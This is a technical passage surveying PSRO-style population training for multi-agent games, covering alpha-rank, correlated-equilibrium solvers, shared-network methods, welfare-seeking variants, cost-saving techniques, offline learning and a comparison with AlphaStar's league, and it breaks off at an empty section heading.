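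Some games with many players are easy to solve. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, and their payoff is the sum of the results. If the payoffs of all players always add up to zero, linear programming can still find an equilibrium. In a test on 100 polymatrix games, Kroupa and Votroubek's version of double oracle came within 0.01 of an equilibrium after an average of about 18 iterations and 0.29 seconds.

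Double oracle's convergence proof still applies with more players, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium the run reaches. The payoff table also grows exponentially with the number of players.

### Playing with unfamiliar partners

The crossroads problem also appears in trained agents, as in the laser-tag experiment that paired agents from separate training runs. Lanctot and colleagues measured it with a joint-policy-correlation matrix. Each row of the matrix is a player 1 from one run and each column a player 2 from one run. The entries are the pair's combined reward, averaged over 100 games. Pairs that trained together are on the diagonal. If D is the average of the diagonal entries and O the average of the others, the proportional loss is

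R = (D − O) / D

The next table compares independent learners with the parallel version of PSRO, which trained ten levels of policies in these experiments. In laser tag, a player scores by hitting the other twice with a beam. In gathering, the players collect apples, and in pathfinding, both players score when they have both reached their destinations.

| Game | Independent: same run | Independent: other runs | Loss | Population: same run | Population: other runs | Loss |
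|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | none |

On the largest laser-tag map, the population method earned almost three times as much with unfamiliar partners as the independent learners did. With these partners, it lost 24.6% of its reward when trained with three levels of policies and 15.6% with five. Going from five levels to ten added little. In gathering and pathfinding, however, independent learners lost almost nothing with unfamiliar partners, and the population method earned less with every kind of partner. Training with a population protects against partners with different habits, but it can reduce reward in games where those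 habits don't matter.

### Alpha-rank and a different kind of best response

Muller and colleagues proposed alpha-rank as a meta-strategy solver for games with many players because each game has only one alpha-rank distribution, and a computer can find it by solving linear equations.

Alpha-rank treats every combination of policies, one per player, as a point in a graph. An arrow leads from one combination to another if they differ in a single player's policy and that player earns more in the second. A random walk then follows the arrows, with a tiny chance of moving against one, and each combination's weight is the share of time the walk spends there. At the crossroads, arrows lead from "both go" and "both wait" to the two combinations in which only one driver goes. No arrow leaves those two, so alpha-rank gives each a weight of about one half.

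In a symmetric two-player game, the points can be single policies, with an arrow from each policy to every policy that beats it. In the A-B-C game (B beats A by 1, C beats B by 10, A beats C by 1), the arrows form a cycle, and alpha-rank gives each policy a weight of 1/3 because only the direction of each win matters. This mixture is not an equilibrium, since C earns 3 on average against it.

An ordinary best response does count margins, which is why alpha-rank's run in the earlier five-policy game never found X, the policy that beats all the others by a tiny amount. Muller and colleagues' remedy, the preference-based best response, maximises

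score(π) = Σ wᵢ · [π beats policy i]

where wᵢ is policy i's alpha-rank weight and the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. X scores 1, the highest possible. With more players, the bracket is 1 if switching to π would raise that player's payoff.

The convergence results concern the graph's sink components. A sink component is a group of points that the arrows connect in both directions, directly or through other points, and that no arrow leaves. Muller and colleagues prove that

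- in symmetric two-player games, the population ends up containing at least a cycle from the game's only sink component;
- when each player has a separate population, this can fail;
- if the oracle may return only new policies with a positive score, the final population contains at least one complete sink component.

They also prove that in a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, some Nash equilibrium uses only policies with positive alpha-rank weight. A population that includes the complete sink component therefore has all the policies needed for an equilibrium, although a Nash solver is still needed to find it.

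Reinforcement learning cannot always optimise the new score, because rewards normally reflect the margin of victory. Maximising average reward also optimises the new score in symmetric two-player games that end only in a win or a loss, because the policy that earns the most on average wins most often.

In randomly generated games with four and five players, the preference-based oracle found a larger share of the sink components than an ordinary best response. Muller and colleagues also found that alpha-rank and projected replicator dynamics did about equally well in Kuhn poker with three to five players. In three-player Leduc poker, alpha-rank lowered NashConv fastest, and weighting all policies equally beat projected replicator dynamics for much of the run. An exact Nash solver was too slow to include. These poker results measure distance from a Nash equilibrium, so they can't show whether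 the players reached a good one.

### Correlated equilibria and Joint PSRO

Drivers solve the crossroads problem with a traffic light. Suppose the light shows green to one driver, chosen at random, and red to the other. A driver who sees green knows that the other has red, so going earns 1 and waiting earns 0. A driver who sees red earns 0 by waiting and −10 by going. Neither gains by disobeying, and each earns 1/2 on average. No Nash equilibrium gives both drivers this much, because in a Nash equilibrium the players randomise separately.

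The light produces a correlated equilibrium. Let σ(a, b) be the probability that the signal recommends policy a to a player and the combination b to the others, and let u be that player's payoff. For every player, every recommended a and every alternative a′, the condition is

Σ σ(a, b) · [u(a′, b) − u(a, b)] ≤ 0

where the sum runs over b. A coarse correlated equilibrium uses the same inequality but sums over both a and b. Here a player must decide whether to follow the signal before seeing it, and anyone who opts out commits to one policy.

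Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between a correlated equilibrium and a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a signal picks one of the three moves at random and recommends it to both players. If both follow it, they draw. A player who instead commits in advance to any one move faces each of the opponent's moves a third of the time and also averages 0, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who has already seen the recommendation "rock" knows that the other will play rock and can win with paper, so it is not a correlated equilibrium.

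*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) introduced Joint PSRO, which uses either correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium. Its solver returns one joint distribution over combinations of policies instead of a separate mixture for each player. In the coarse version, each player trains one response to the other players' policies, sampled jointly from that distribution. In the correlated version, each player trains a response for every policy the signal might recommend, against what the others do when it recommends that policy. This version needs more training runs per iteration.

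Both versions converge in finite games with exact responses, by the same argument as double oracle, but the run takes exponentially long in the worst case. The solver needs only linear constraints, unlike a Nash solver, so a computer can easily handle any number of players as long as the table of combinations fits in memory.

Most games have many correlated equilibria, so the solver needs a rule for choosing one. Marris and colleagues choose the distribution with the largest Gini impurity,

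1 − Σ σ(a)²

which is highest when the probability spreads evenly over all combinations. This always gives exactly one answer, and a standard quadratic program finds it.

The maximum-Gini correlated equilibrium is unique, but it can still give poor payoffs. At the crossroads, it has both drivers waiting 31% of the time, each driver crossing alone 33% of the time, and a crash 3% of the time. Each driver's average payoff is 0, the same as in the bad Nash equilibrium. Marris and colleagues describe a stricter variant in which following the signal must beat disobeying it by the largest margin the game allows, and at the crossroads only the fair traffic light satisfies it. Choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff wouldn't single out the fair light, because "driver 1 always goes" has the same total.

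Marris and colleagues tested Joint PSRO with exact responses and exact payoffs. In three-player Kuhn poker, several solvers converged to a coarse correlated equilibrium. In Trade Comm, two players with identical payoffs must develop a code for arranging a trade. All the solvers that computed an exact coarse correlated equilibrium reached the highest possible total payoff, while the traditional PSRO solvers did not. In Sheriff, a smuggler negotiates with an official who may search the cargo or take a bribe, and Joint PSRO again reached the highest possible total payoff.

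Part of this success came from how the software breaks ties. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, found that the standard best-response program always picks the first of several equally good actions, which helps players agree on a convention by accident. When they made it break ties at random, Joint PSRO still converged to an equilibrium, but it no longer reached the best total payoff in Trade Comm or Sheriff. This doesn't affect the convergence theorem, but it makes the evidence that the method finds good equilibria much weaker.

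### One network for all policies

Training a separate network for every policy of every player becomes impractical in complex games. Liu and colleagues' method, NeuPL-JPSRO, stores all the policies in one network. Each policy has its own short list of numbers, which the network takes as input to play that policy.

Sharing a network between policies can break the convergence proof, which assumes that old policies never change. Suppose player 1 openly chooses left, middle or right, and player 2 wins by choosing a different option. If player 1 always chooses left, player 2's training never covers middle or right. Player 2's untrained responses to those choices would stay fixed in a separate frozen network, but later training can change them in a shared one, which can also change the best response to this old policy.

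To prevent this, each iteration trains new policies against a frozen copy of the whole network. The shared network then learns to imitate the new policies, and a penalty discourages changes to the old ones. If both steps are exact, the method converges as Joint PSRO does. In six small games, it approached a coarse correlated equilibrium about as quickly as Joint PSRO with exact responses, and it stored up to 64 policies per player.

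Liu and colleagues also tried two larger tasks. In the first, two players controlled the front and rear legs of a simulated cheetah and received the same reward for speed. Early on, the rear player learned to lift the untrained front legs off the ground, and later the two ran together. After 16 policies, the average reward was higher than with ordinary self-play.

The second was a game of capture-the-flag between two teams of two. To check for convergence, the researchers trained new opponents with standard reinforcement learning. These opponents could still improve on the population's strategies in the first five iterations, but not in the sixth. Opponents trained from scratch stopped finding improvements after only three iterations, so an oracle that weak would have ended the run too early. Opponents that reused the population's perception and memory layers kept finding them for longer.

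### Crowds and teams

In some games with very many players, each player is affected by the others only through what the crowd does as a whole. A mean-field game replaces the individuals with the distribution of the whole crowd, so the number of players no longer matters. PSRO doesn't carry over directly, because the payoff against a mixture of policies need not be an average of the table entries for those policies. Suppose the delay on a bridge grows with the square of the share of drivers using it. The delay is 1 if everyone uses the bridge and 0 if nobody does, but if half do, it is 1/4 rather than the average, 1/2.

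*Learning Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2021) replaces the exact solver with either repeated small adjustments of the weights or general-purpose optimisation, and shows convergence to Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. Wang and Wellman's *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis for Mean Field Games* (2021) notes that this method and its own main method both need many simulated games. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, Wang and Wellman also tried learning a model of the payoffs from simulated play.

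Two-team games such as bridge, where teammates share a reward and one team gains what the other loses, are more tractable in theory. If teammates can agree on a joint plan in advance, including a random choice between plans, each team acts like one player. The game is then two-player and zero-sum, so it again has a single value and interchangeable equilibria. Researchers call a Nash equilibrium between such teams a team-maxmin equilibrium with a coordination device, or TMECor. The hard part is the response oracle, which has to train several agents to cooperate even though they see different information and cannot communicate during play.

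McAleer, Farina and colleagues, in *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games*, use cooperative reinforcement learning to compute each team's joint best response. The method in *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024) trains teammates one after another, each accounting for the changes made by those before it. In theory, this never lowers the team's reward. The problem is even harder when players have different abilities. According to *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024), applying PSRO directly to large team games is infeasible.

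### Aiming for a good outcome

Even a unique equilibrium can be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. Mutual betrayal is the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium, so neither PSRO with a Nash solver nor Joint PSRO can end at cooperation.

Accepting an approximate equilibrium can change the players' welfare. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) studies equilibria that also resist joint deviations by several players. In a prisoner's dilemma, welfare rose from 0.4 to 1.0 when the limit on what one player could gain by deviating rose from 0 to 0.1. Two runs that both stop at a small NashConv can therefore produce very different outcomes.

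The choice of welfare measure also affects which outcome counts as best. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models on such games, compares several measures in Chicken, where each player hopes the other will give way. Mutual cooperation and one player giving way often tie for the highest total payoff. Measures that also consider how evenly the players share the gains select only mutual cooperation.

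One such measure is the Nash bargaining score, the product of what each player gains compared with having no deal:

(u₁ − d₁) · (u₂ − d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the payoffs without a deal. If those are 0, a deal worth 5 to each player scores 25, while one worth 10 and 1 scores only 10 despite its larger total. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* uses this score as a meta-strategy solver. The researchers tested it on Colored Trails, in which two players offer trades to a third and all use coloured chips to move towards a flag. They measured how far the outcomes were from those in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Bargaining solvers took five of the top six places, and the best beat the next by 3 points. By comparison, finishing one step closer to the flag is worth 25.

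They then tested agents against people in Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide a pool of items. Each player values the whole pool at 10, but neither knows how much the other values each item, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The researchers trained over 100 PSRO agents and chose the two most competitive, the most cooperative and the fairest, plus one agent trained by self-play. The 129 participants who faced the agents earned money for each point:

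| Agent | Human's points | Agent's points | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

People playing each other averaged 6.93, and the researchers judged only the fair agent's average comparable. But the self-play agent earned the most for itself, so its owner might prefer it. The competitive agents did badly on both measures, which is a reason not to choose agents for a mixed-motive game by how well they do against other agents.

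None of these agents used the bargaining solver. The fair and competitive agents used maximum-Gini equilibria, and the cooperative one used equal weights. Unlike the competitive agents' response oracles, those of the fair and cooperative agents were trained to maximise the product of both players' payoffs. This fits the results of Wang and Wellman (2024), who varied both the solver and the oracle's objective in *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. The objective was pivotal in steering a run towards higher welfare, and a well-chosen solver improved the results further.

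If the objective changes, a new policy may no longer be a best response, which weakens the link to equilibrium. Nguyen, Gu and Wellman (2025), in *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, still train responses to the current solution. At each iteration they also create an exploration policy that imitates high-welfare behaviour, to steer the search towards better equilibria.

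Another way to narrow the choice is to exclude equilibria that depend on empty threats. Suppose one player offers a split of 10 points and the other threatens to refuse anything below 9. Offering 9 is then a best response, and the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but if the second player were offered 5, refusing would leave them with nothing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats because it requires players to act in their own interest after every possible offer. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) keeps the order of moves in the restricted game so that the solver can check for subgame perfection. On a set of games that included bargaining with outside offers, PSRO approached equilibrium faster when new policies trained against subgame-perfect equilibria than against ordinary Nash equilibria.

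## What does a run cost, and how can it be made cheaper?

Each iteration of a PSRO run trains a new policy for each player and plays the policies against each other to fill in the payoff matrix. The amount of training grows in proportion to the number of iterations, but the matrix grows faster. With n players and K policies each, it has Kⁿ entries, and the K-th policy of each player adds Kⁿ − (K − 1)ⁿ of them. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on simulation-free PSRO, give an example with four players, ten policies each and 1,000 games per entry. The tenth iteration adds 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 entries, which take about 3.4 million games to fill in, while training one response usually takes about 10,000 games.

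Which cost is larger depends mostly on how accurately the trainer wants to know the payoffs. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, typically played 30 games per entry, while Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, played 1,000. The table compares the two choices when every policy trains for 10,000 games:

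| Players | Policies per player | Training games | Matrix, 30 games per entry | Matrix, 1,000 games per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 400,000 | 12,000 | 400,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 million | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 3 | 20 | 600,000 | 240,000 | 8 million |
| 4 | 20 | 800,000 | 4.8 million | 160 million |

Thirty games give only a rough estimate. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the average of 30 games between equal players typically misses the true value by about 0.18. When Liu and colleagues timed their runs, simulation took much longer than training, but they used small games and small networks. When a response needs millions of training games, training can easily take longer than simulation.

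### Training several policies at once

Lanctot and colleagues proposed the first parallel form of PSRO in 2017 and used it in their laser-tag experiments. They called it deep cognitive hierarchies, after a model from behavioural economics in which people reason at different levels and respond to a mixture of the levels below their own. For n players, the trainer fixes the number of levels K in advance and starts nK processes, one for each player at each level. Each process trains one policy against a mixture of the opponents' lower-level policies. It periodically saves its policy to a central disk and loads the latest versions of the others.

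Each process also adjusts its mixture from sampled games, so no process has to store the payoff matrix. With five players and 20 levels, the matrix would have 3.2 million entries, while the 100 processes together store about 10,000 policy copies. But a neural network takes far more memory than a single number, so avoiding the matrix saves memory only when there are many players or levels.

The weakness of the method is that every level trains against slightly outdated copies of opponents that are still changing. If level 1 changes its policy, level 2 has to find a new response, and then so does level 3. McAleer and colleagues tested the method on random matrix games, letting each policy jump straight to an exact best response, and it almost never converged. Small random differences in the computed equilibria kept the lower levels changing. Gradually lowering the learning rate made the method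 converge, but slowly, and the right schedule is hard to find with neural networks. In two-player Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues saw NashConv level off early and suspected that the outdated copies were the cause.

Pipeline PSRO (McAleer et al., 2020) trains several policies in parallel but freezes them one at a time. Suppose policies 1 to 5 are frozen and three processes are training policies 6, 7 and 8. Policy 6 trains against the restricted equilibrium of policies 1 to 5, policy 7 against that of 1 to 6, and policy 8 against that of 1 to 7. The trainer recomputes these equilibria regularly. When policy 6 has stopped improving by more than a set amount, the trainer freezes it and starts training policy 9. Policy 7 now faces only frozen opponents, so Pipeline PSRO keeps double oracle's convergence guarantee. Doubling the number of processes less than doubles the speed, because the higher-numbered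 policies spend part of their training on opponents that later change.

McAleer and colleagues compared Pipeline PSRO with deep cognitive hierarchies, rectified Nash and a naive parallel version in which every process trains a response to the same mixture. In random matrix games with 15 to 120 policies, Pipeline PSRO matched or beat all of them in every test, and its lead seemed to grow with the size of the game. In Leduc poker, with three processes for each method, it reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as the naive version. The other two never reached a low exploitability.

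The largest test of Pipeline PSRO was Barrage Stratego, a board game in which each player has eight pieces and hides their identities from the opponent. Its tree of possible plays has roughly 10⁵⁰ nodes. After 820,000 training games, Pipeline PSRO won between 65% and 81% of its games against each of the four existing programs, and 71% on average. It was the strongest program for the game in 2020, but the earlier programs could not beat even intermediate human players. McAleer and colleagues could not compute exploitability in a game this large. They reported that each new response won less than the one before, which could mean that the population was getting stronger or that the oracle was having trouble finding good responses.

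### One network for the whole population

Parallel training shortens a run but doesn't reduce the total computation. In *NeuPL*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) point out that every new policy in Pipeline PSRO still has to learn the game's basic skills from scratch. They also find it hard to decide when a policy is finished, because a trainer can't easily distinguish a best response from a policy that has only temporarily stopped improving.

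NeuPL (neural population learning) stores the whole population in one network. The network's input is the game situation and the mixture of opponents to beat, and it plays a different policy for each mixture. Given "always policy 1", for example, it plays the response to policy 1. All policies train together and none stops early, so a skill learned for one is available to the rest. If the solver assigns the same mixture to two places in the population, both hold the same policy, so the population grows only when the equilibrium changes. The same group later extended NeuPL to games with many players and shared interests.

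The network also greatly reduces the computation needed for the payoff matrix. Reinforcement learning already produces estimates of how well each policy does against each opponent, and NeuPL trains a small additional network to summarise them as payoffs. The trainer can then read the whole matrix from this second network without playing separate games.

Liu and colleagues tested NeuPL on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players walk around a map collecting items, see only a small area in front of them, and compare their collections when they meet. They matched a NeuPL population of up to eight policies against PSRO populations of eight, letting each side choose its best mixture. NeuPL won, even when PSRO's policies had received twice as many updates. PSRO did no better when each new policy started from the previous policy's network. These matches compare the populations with each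 other but don't measure how far either is from equilibrium.

A second experiment suggests why sharing helped. Liu and colleagues fixed a mixture of NeuPL policies and trained new opponents to beat it. An opponent trained from scratch slowly learned to beat a mixture of two simple policies, but failed against mixtures of four or seven policies even after long training. Opponents that started with NeuPL's perception and memory layers found ways to beat these larger mixtures. The group saw the same pattern in a later capture-the-flag test.

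Sharing one network among policies can reduce accuracy because training one policy may change another. The proof that NeuPL converges to a sequence of best responses assumes that each policy eventually reaches a best response, which nobody can check for a large network. Simplex-NeuPL, a 2022 extension, sometimes trains against a random mixture of the population instead of the one the solver chose. The network then learns to respond to any such mixture, including mixtures of opponents with very different strengths. According to the self-play survey by Zhang and colleagues, this makes the policies more robust.

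### Combining responses to single opponents

Mixed-Oracles, a method by Smith, Anthony and Wellman, reuses earlier training. In ordinary PSRO, most of the policies in the new mixture were already in earlier ones, so the new policy trains again against opponents that earlier policies already trained against. Mixed-Oracles trains only against the opponent's newest policy. It keeps one response to each opponent policy and combines these into a response to the whole mixture.

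Each stored response includes an estimate of how much every action would earn against its opponent. Mixed-Oracles averages these estimates, weighted by the opponent's meta-strategy, and plays the action with the highest average. Suppose the opponent plays rock or paper with equal probability:

| Action | Value against rock | Value against paper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
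| Paper | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Paper has the highest average and is the true best response, and the trainer found it without playing any games against the mixture. The averaged policy is less accurate in longer games because Smith and colleagues kept the weights fixed during a game. In the earlier two-round example, the opponent repeats its first move. If the averaged policy's estimates ignore the first round, it would play paper twice and earn 1, while the best response earns 3/2.

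Smith and colleagues tested Mixed-Oracles in a small version of Gathering, where players harvest apples that grow back faster when other apples remain nearby. It needed about half as many iterations as PSRO and a quarter of the training steps, and its solution had about 30% less regret (the amount players could gain by deviating). In Leduc poker it found a comparable solution in far fewer steps. They measured regret only against policies from these runs and some separate PSRO runs, so the true regret may be higher. Zhou and colleagues later found that Mixed-Oracles did badly in matrix games, and that it did worse than self-play in a random game with 120 policies.

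The second method, Mixed-Opponents, instead averages the opponent policies' value estimates and trains against the single resulting policy. Suppose one opponent policy gives rock a value of 1, scissors 0.8 and paper −1, and another gives paper 1, scissors 0.8 and rock −1. The averages are 0 for rock, 0 for paper and 0.8 for scissors, so the new policy trains against scissors and learns rock. The best response to an equal mixture of the two policies would have been paper. Smith and colleagues argue that rock can be more useful, because scissors has a high value in both opponent policies and the player may already be able to beat rock and paper.

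In a two-player version of Gathering, Mixed-Opponents had half as much regret as PSRO after 25 iterations and kept improving. It also works with more than two players, and with three it found a solution of similar quality in half as much training. But a response to the averaged opponent may not do well against the actual mixture, so double oracle's convergence proof doesn't cover Mixed-Opponents.

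### Learning the weights during training

Efficient PSRO, from Zhou and colleagues, does away with the payoff matrix. It uses the same loop as Anytime PSRO, which appeared at about the same time, and changes the weights of the frozen opponents while the response policy trains against them. It sets those weights using each frozen policy's results in the training games, so it needs no further games.

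Zhou and colleagues added two ways to save time. They start each iteration with weights for the enlarged population that preserve the previous result, instead of resetting all weights to be equal. They also train several responses in parallel, as in Pipeline PSRO.

In Kuhn and Leduc poker, Efficient PSRO reached a NashConv similar to that of other versions of PSRO with less than a tenth of the games and less than a fiftieth of the running time. It needed fewer games because it does not fill a payoff matrix. The standard runs trained 100 policies for 10,000 games each, or 1 million in total, and then used 10 million more to fill a 100 × 100 matrix at 1,000 games per entry. At 100 games per entry, the matrix would have taken only 1 million games, and dropping it would have halved the total. Much of the saving in running time came from parallel training. The method handles only two players,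 because with more players it is unclear how to choose the opponents' weights.

### Keeping only a window of policies

Without a payoff matrix, all information about old opponents comes from the training games. As the population grows, the new policy plays fewer games against each opponent, so it gets less practice and the weights become less accurate. Liu and colleagues' 2026 simulation-free method limits the population to a window of 30 policies.

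When the window is full, the method drops one old policy for each new one. It estimates the payoff matrix from the average results during training. This estimate is inaccurate because the new policy was still learning when it played most of those games. The method then clusters the policies by strength, as Czarnecki and colleagues did, and removes the policy with the smallest weight in the weakest cluster. A policy with a low average result can therefore stay if it beats a strong opponent.

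The method ran 1.81 times as fast as ordinary PSRO in five-card Goofspiel, 2.58 times as fast in Leduc poker and 6.23 times as fast in a three-player version of Goofspiel. Its exploitability in the two-player games was also lower than PSRO's, and in Leduc poker it was slightly lower than that of PSD-PSRO, the best of the other methods. Removing policies at random made the results much worse, as did leaving the window unlimited. Liu and colleagues also combined the method with other improvements. Adding a reward for diversity helped only in Leduc poker, and adding Anytime PSRO's way of learning weights helped only in Goofspiel.

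To compare populations fairly, Liu and colleagues based the accuracy figures on an equilibrium mixture for every method, which requires the accurate payoff matrix that their method avoids. The results show that the window contains good policies, but a user who never simulates the accurate matrix would have to settle for a mixture based on the rough matrix. The user could avoid this by simulating the 30 × 30 matrix once, at the end of the run.

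Dropping policies also removes the usual convergence guarantee. In the A-B-C game (B beats A by 1, C beats B by 10, A beats C by 1), the equilibrium uses all three policies, so a window of two can't contain it. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that PSRO with a bounded population converges, which relies on the sum of the players' payoffs never falling. But in a zero-sum game that sum is always 0, so it can't be used to measure progress or rule out cycles.

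### One set of training games for all players

In ordinary PSRO, each player learns only from the games in its own training run. Bighashdel and colleagues instead collect one set of games in which all players follow their current meta-strategies, and train every player's response on it. Their method, Joint Experience Best Response, divides the number of training games by the number of players, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to fill in the payoff matrix.

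The games contain only what the current policies do. If no current policy ever raises with a weak hand, there is no data on what that raise would earn, even though the best response might depend on it. In Kuhn poker, where the current policies reach almost every situation, the method stayed close to PSRO. In Leduc poker, a simple version stopped improving at a much higher NashConv than PSRO.

Bighashdel and colleagues tried three remedies:

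- A cautious version copies the current meta-strategy wherever the data contain too few examples of an action. It improved on the simple version but remained well behind PSRO, even though the researchers chose the best threshold for "too few" at every iteration.
- An exploring version makes players depart from their meta-strategies with probability δ. Random actions helped most at δ = 0.1 and did harm above 0.4. Using the actions of the response currently in training worked much better, with the best result at δ = 0.5.
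- A hybrid version trains each player separately, as in ordinary PSRO, in every tenth or thirtieth iteration.

In Leduc poker, ordinary PSRO used 2 million training games over 100 iterations. The exploring version came close to PSRO's NashConv with 1 million games, and matched it with about 1.1 million after adding separate training in every tenth iteration. In three simulated physics games with continuous movement, the exploring version also did about as well as PSRO, although the researchers could only estimate NashConv there, using trained opponents.

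Bighashdel and colleagues prove that exploration adds at most 2Rδ to the error of the final equilibrium, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. At δ = 0.5 the bound equals R, which is the most a player could gain by deviating, so it rules nothing out. Only the experiments support using that much exploration.

### Working from recorded games

Sometimes there is no simulator, only records of past games. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Wellman, 2026) trains several neural networks on these records to predict what happens after each action, then runs PSRO entirely inside this learned model.

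A policy trained in a learned model may exploit mistakes in the model instead of weaknesses in the opponent. Nguyen and Wellman discourage this by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the networks disagree:

reward = predicted reward − λρ

Here ρ is the largest difference between any two networks' predictions of the players' rewards, and λ controls how cautious the policy is. In some training games the opponent plays at random and the policy tries only to keep ρ low. This favours policies for which the model can predict the rewards from many possible replies, which helps because an equilibrium is only as reliable as the predictions about deviations from it. The meta-strategy solver is also cautious, and tries to limit worst-case regret over the range of payoffs that the networks predict for each policy.

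The test used a bargaining game adapted from Deal or No Deal. The records came either from players who acted at random or from a mixture of five equilibria that PSRO had found with a simulator. The table shows the average regret of the final solutions in the real game over ten runs, where lower is better. Both alternatives also run PSRO in a learned model, but without the penalties or the cautious solver. One also mixes its solution with a policy that imitates the recorded players.

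| Recorded games | Who played them | Cautious method | Model alone | Model and imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Equilibrium players | 2.02 | 2.38 | 2.82 |
| 500 | Random players | 4.23 | 5.09 | 3.85 |
| 1,000 | Equilibrium players | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | Random players | 2.40 | 3.74 | 2.96 |
| 2,000 | Equilibrium players | 0.88 | 1.40 | 1.92 |
| 2,000 | Random players | 1.66 | 3.28 | 2.83 |

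The cautious method had the lowest regret in five of the six cases, although its lead with 1,000 equilibrium games was well within the spread between runs. With 500 random games, imitation did slightly better, probably because there was too little data for the networks' disagreement to be a useful guide. Imitation did badly when the records came from equilibrium players because, as in the crossroads example, a mixture of several equilibria need not be an equilibrium.

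Runs with stronger penalties tended to have more accurate payoff estimates but not always lower regret, probably because a very cautious policy avoids unfamiliar actions that might be best. Moderate values of λ worked best. Nguyen and Wellman tuned λ on one of the six datasets, using the real game to measure regret, which is impossible with only recorded games.

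## How does it compare with other training methods?

Neural fictitious self-play was the first method researchers compared with PSRO. Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced it in 2016 as a deep-learning version of fictitious play. It trains two networks for each player. One uses reinforcement learning to learn a best response to the opponent's average play. The other learns to imitate the first network's past actions, so it approximates the player's own average play. The second network is the final strategy, and the trainer does not have to store old policies.

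Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with neural fictitious self-play on Leduc poker with two and three players. PSRO and its parallel variant improved faster at the start, possibly because their meta-strategies were better targets than equal weights. Both then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended at a lower exploitability.

Lanctot and colleagues suspect that PSRO stalled because it randomises only once, when it draws a whole policy at the start of a game. If a mixture contains ten policies that never randomise, and only one of them ever raises twice, then a player who has raised twice must be following that policy, and an opponent can learn to beat its fixed remaining moves. Good poker strategies often need to randomise late in the game, and the averaging network can do so because it has imitated many versions of the best response. XDO's results fit this explanation, since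 XDO mixes at every decision and needed far fewer iterations than PSRO in the same game.

PSRO won more than neural fictitious self-play against three fixed opponents: a player that acts at random, a strategy computed by 500 passes of counterfactual regret minimisation, and a version of that strategy that always takes its most likely action. This was presumably because PSRO's policies had trained specifically to exploit other policies' mistakes. Lanctot and colleagues concluded that PSRO may give up some precision to be able to adapt to different opponents.

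### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that DeepMind published in 2019, is probably the best-known result of training with a population. Its agents first imitated human games, then improved by reinforcement learning in a league of current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones. The main agents, one for each of the game's three races, were trained to beat all the others. Main exploiters trained mostly against the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. *Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes the league as an ensemble in which some agents try to exploit specific weaknesses of others.

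The main agents played about a third of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against frozen ones. The league chose frozen opponents by how hard they were to beat. If p is the learner's chance of beating an opponent, that opponent's weight is proportional to

(1 − p)ᵏ

where k controls how strongly the league favours hard opponents. With k = 2, an opponent that the learner beats half the time has weight 0.25, and one that it beats 90% of the time has weight 0.01. The learner therefore meets the first 25 times as often.

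Like PSRO, the league keeps old policies and uses match results to decide how often a learner meets each of them. But its weights depend only on the learner's own results, whereas a Nash solver also uses the old policies' results against each other. In the league, ten near-copies of one strong opponent therefore get ten times the weight of a single copy. The convergence proof for double oracle does not apply to the league, because the main agents keep learning while others train against them and there is no test for whether an agent has found a best response.

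AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. This shows that a league can produce very strong play in a huge game, but not how PSRO would have done with the same computing power. It also doesn't show how exploitable the agents were, which nobody can calculate exactly in StarCraft.

### A benchmark with exact exploitability

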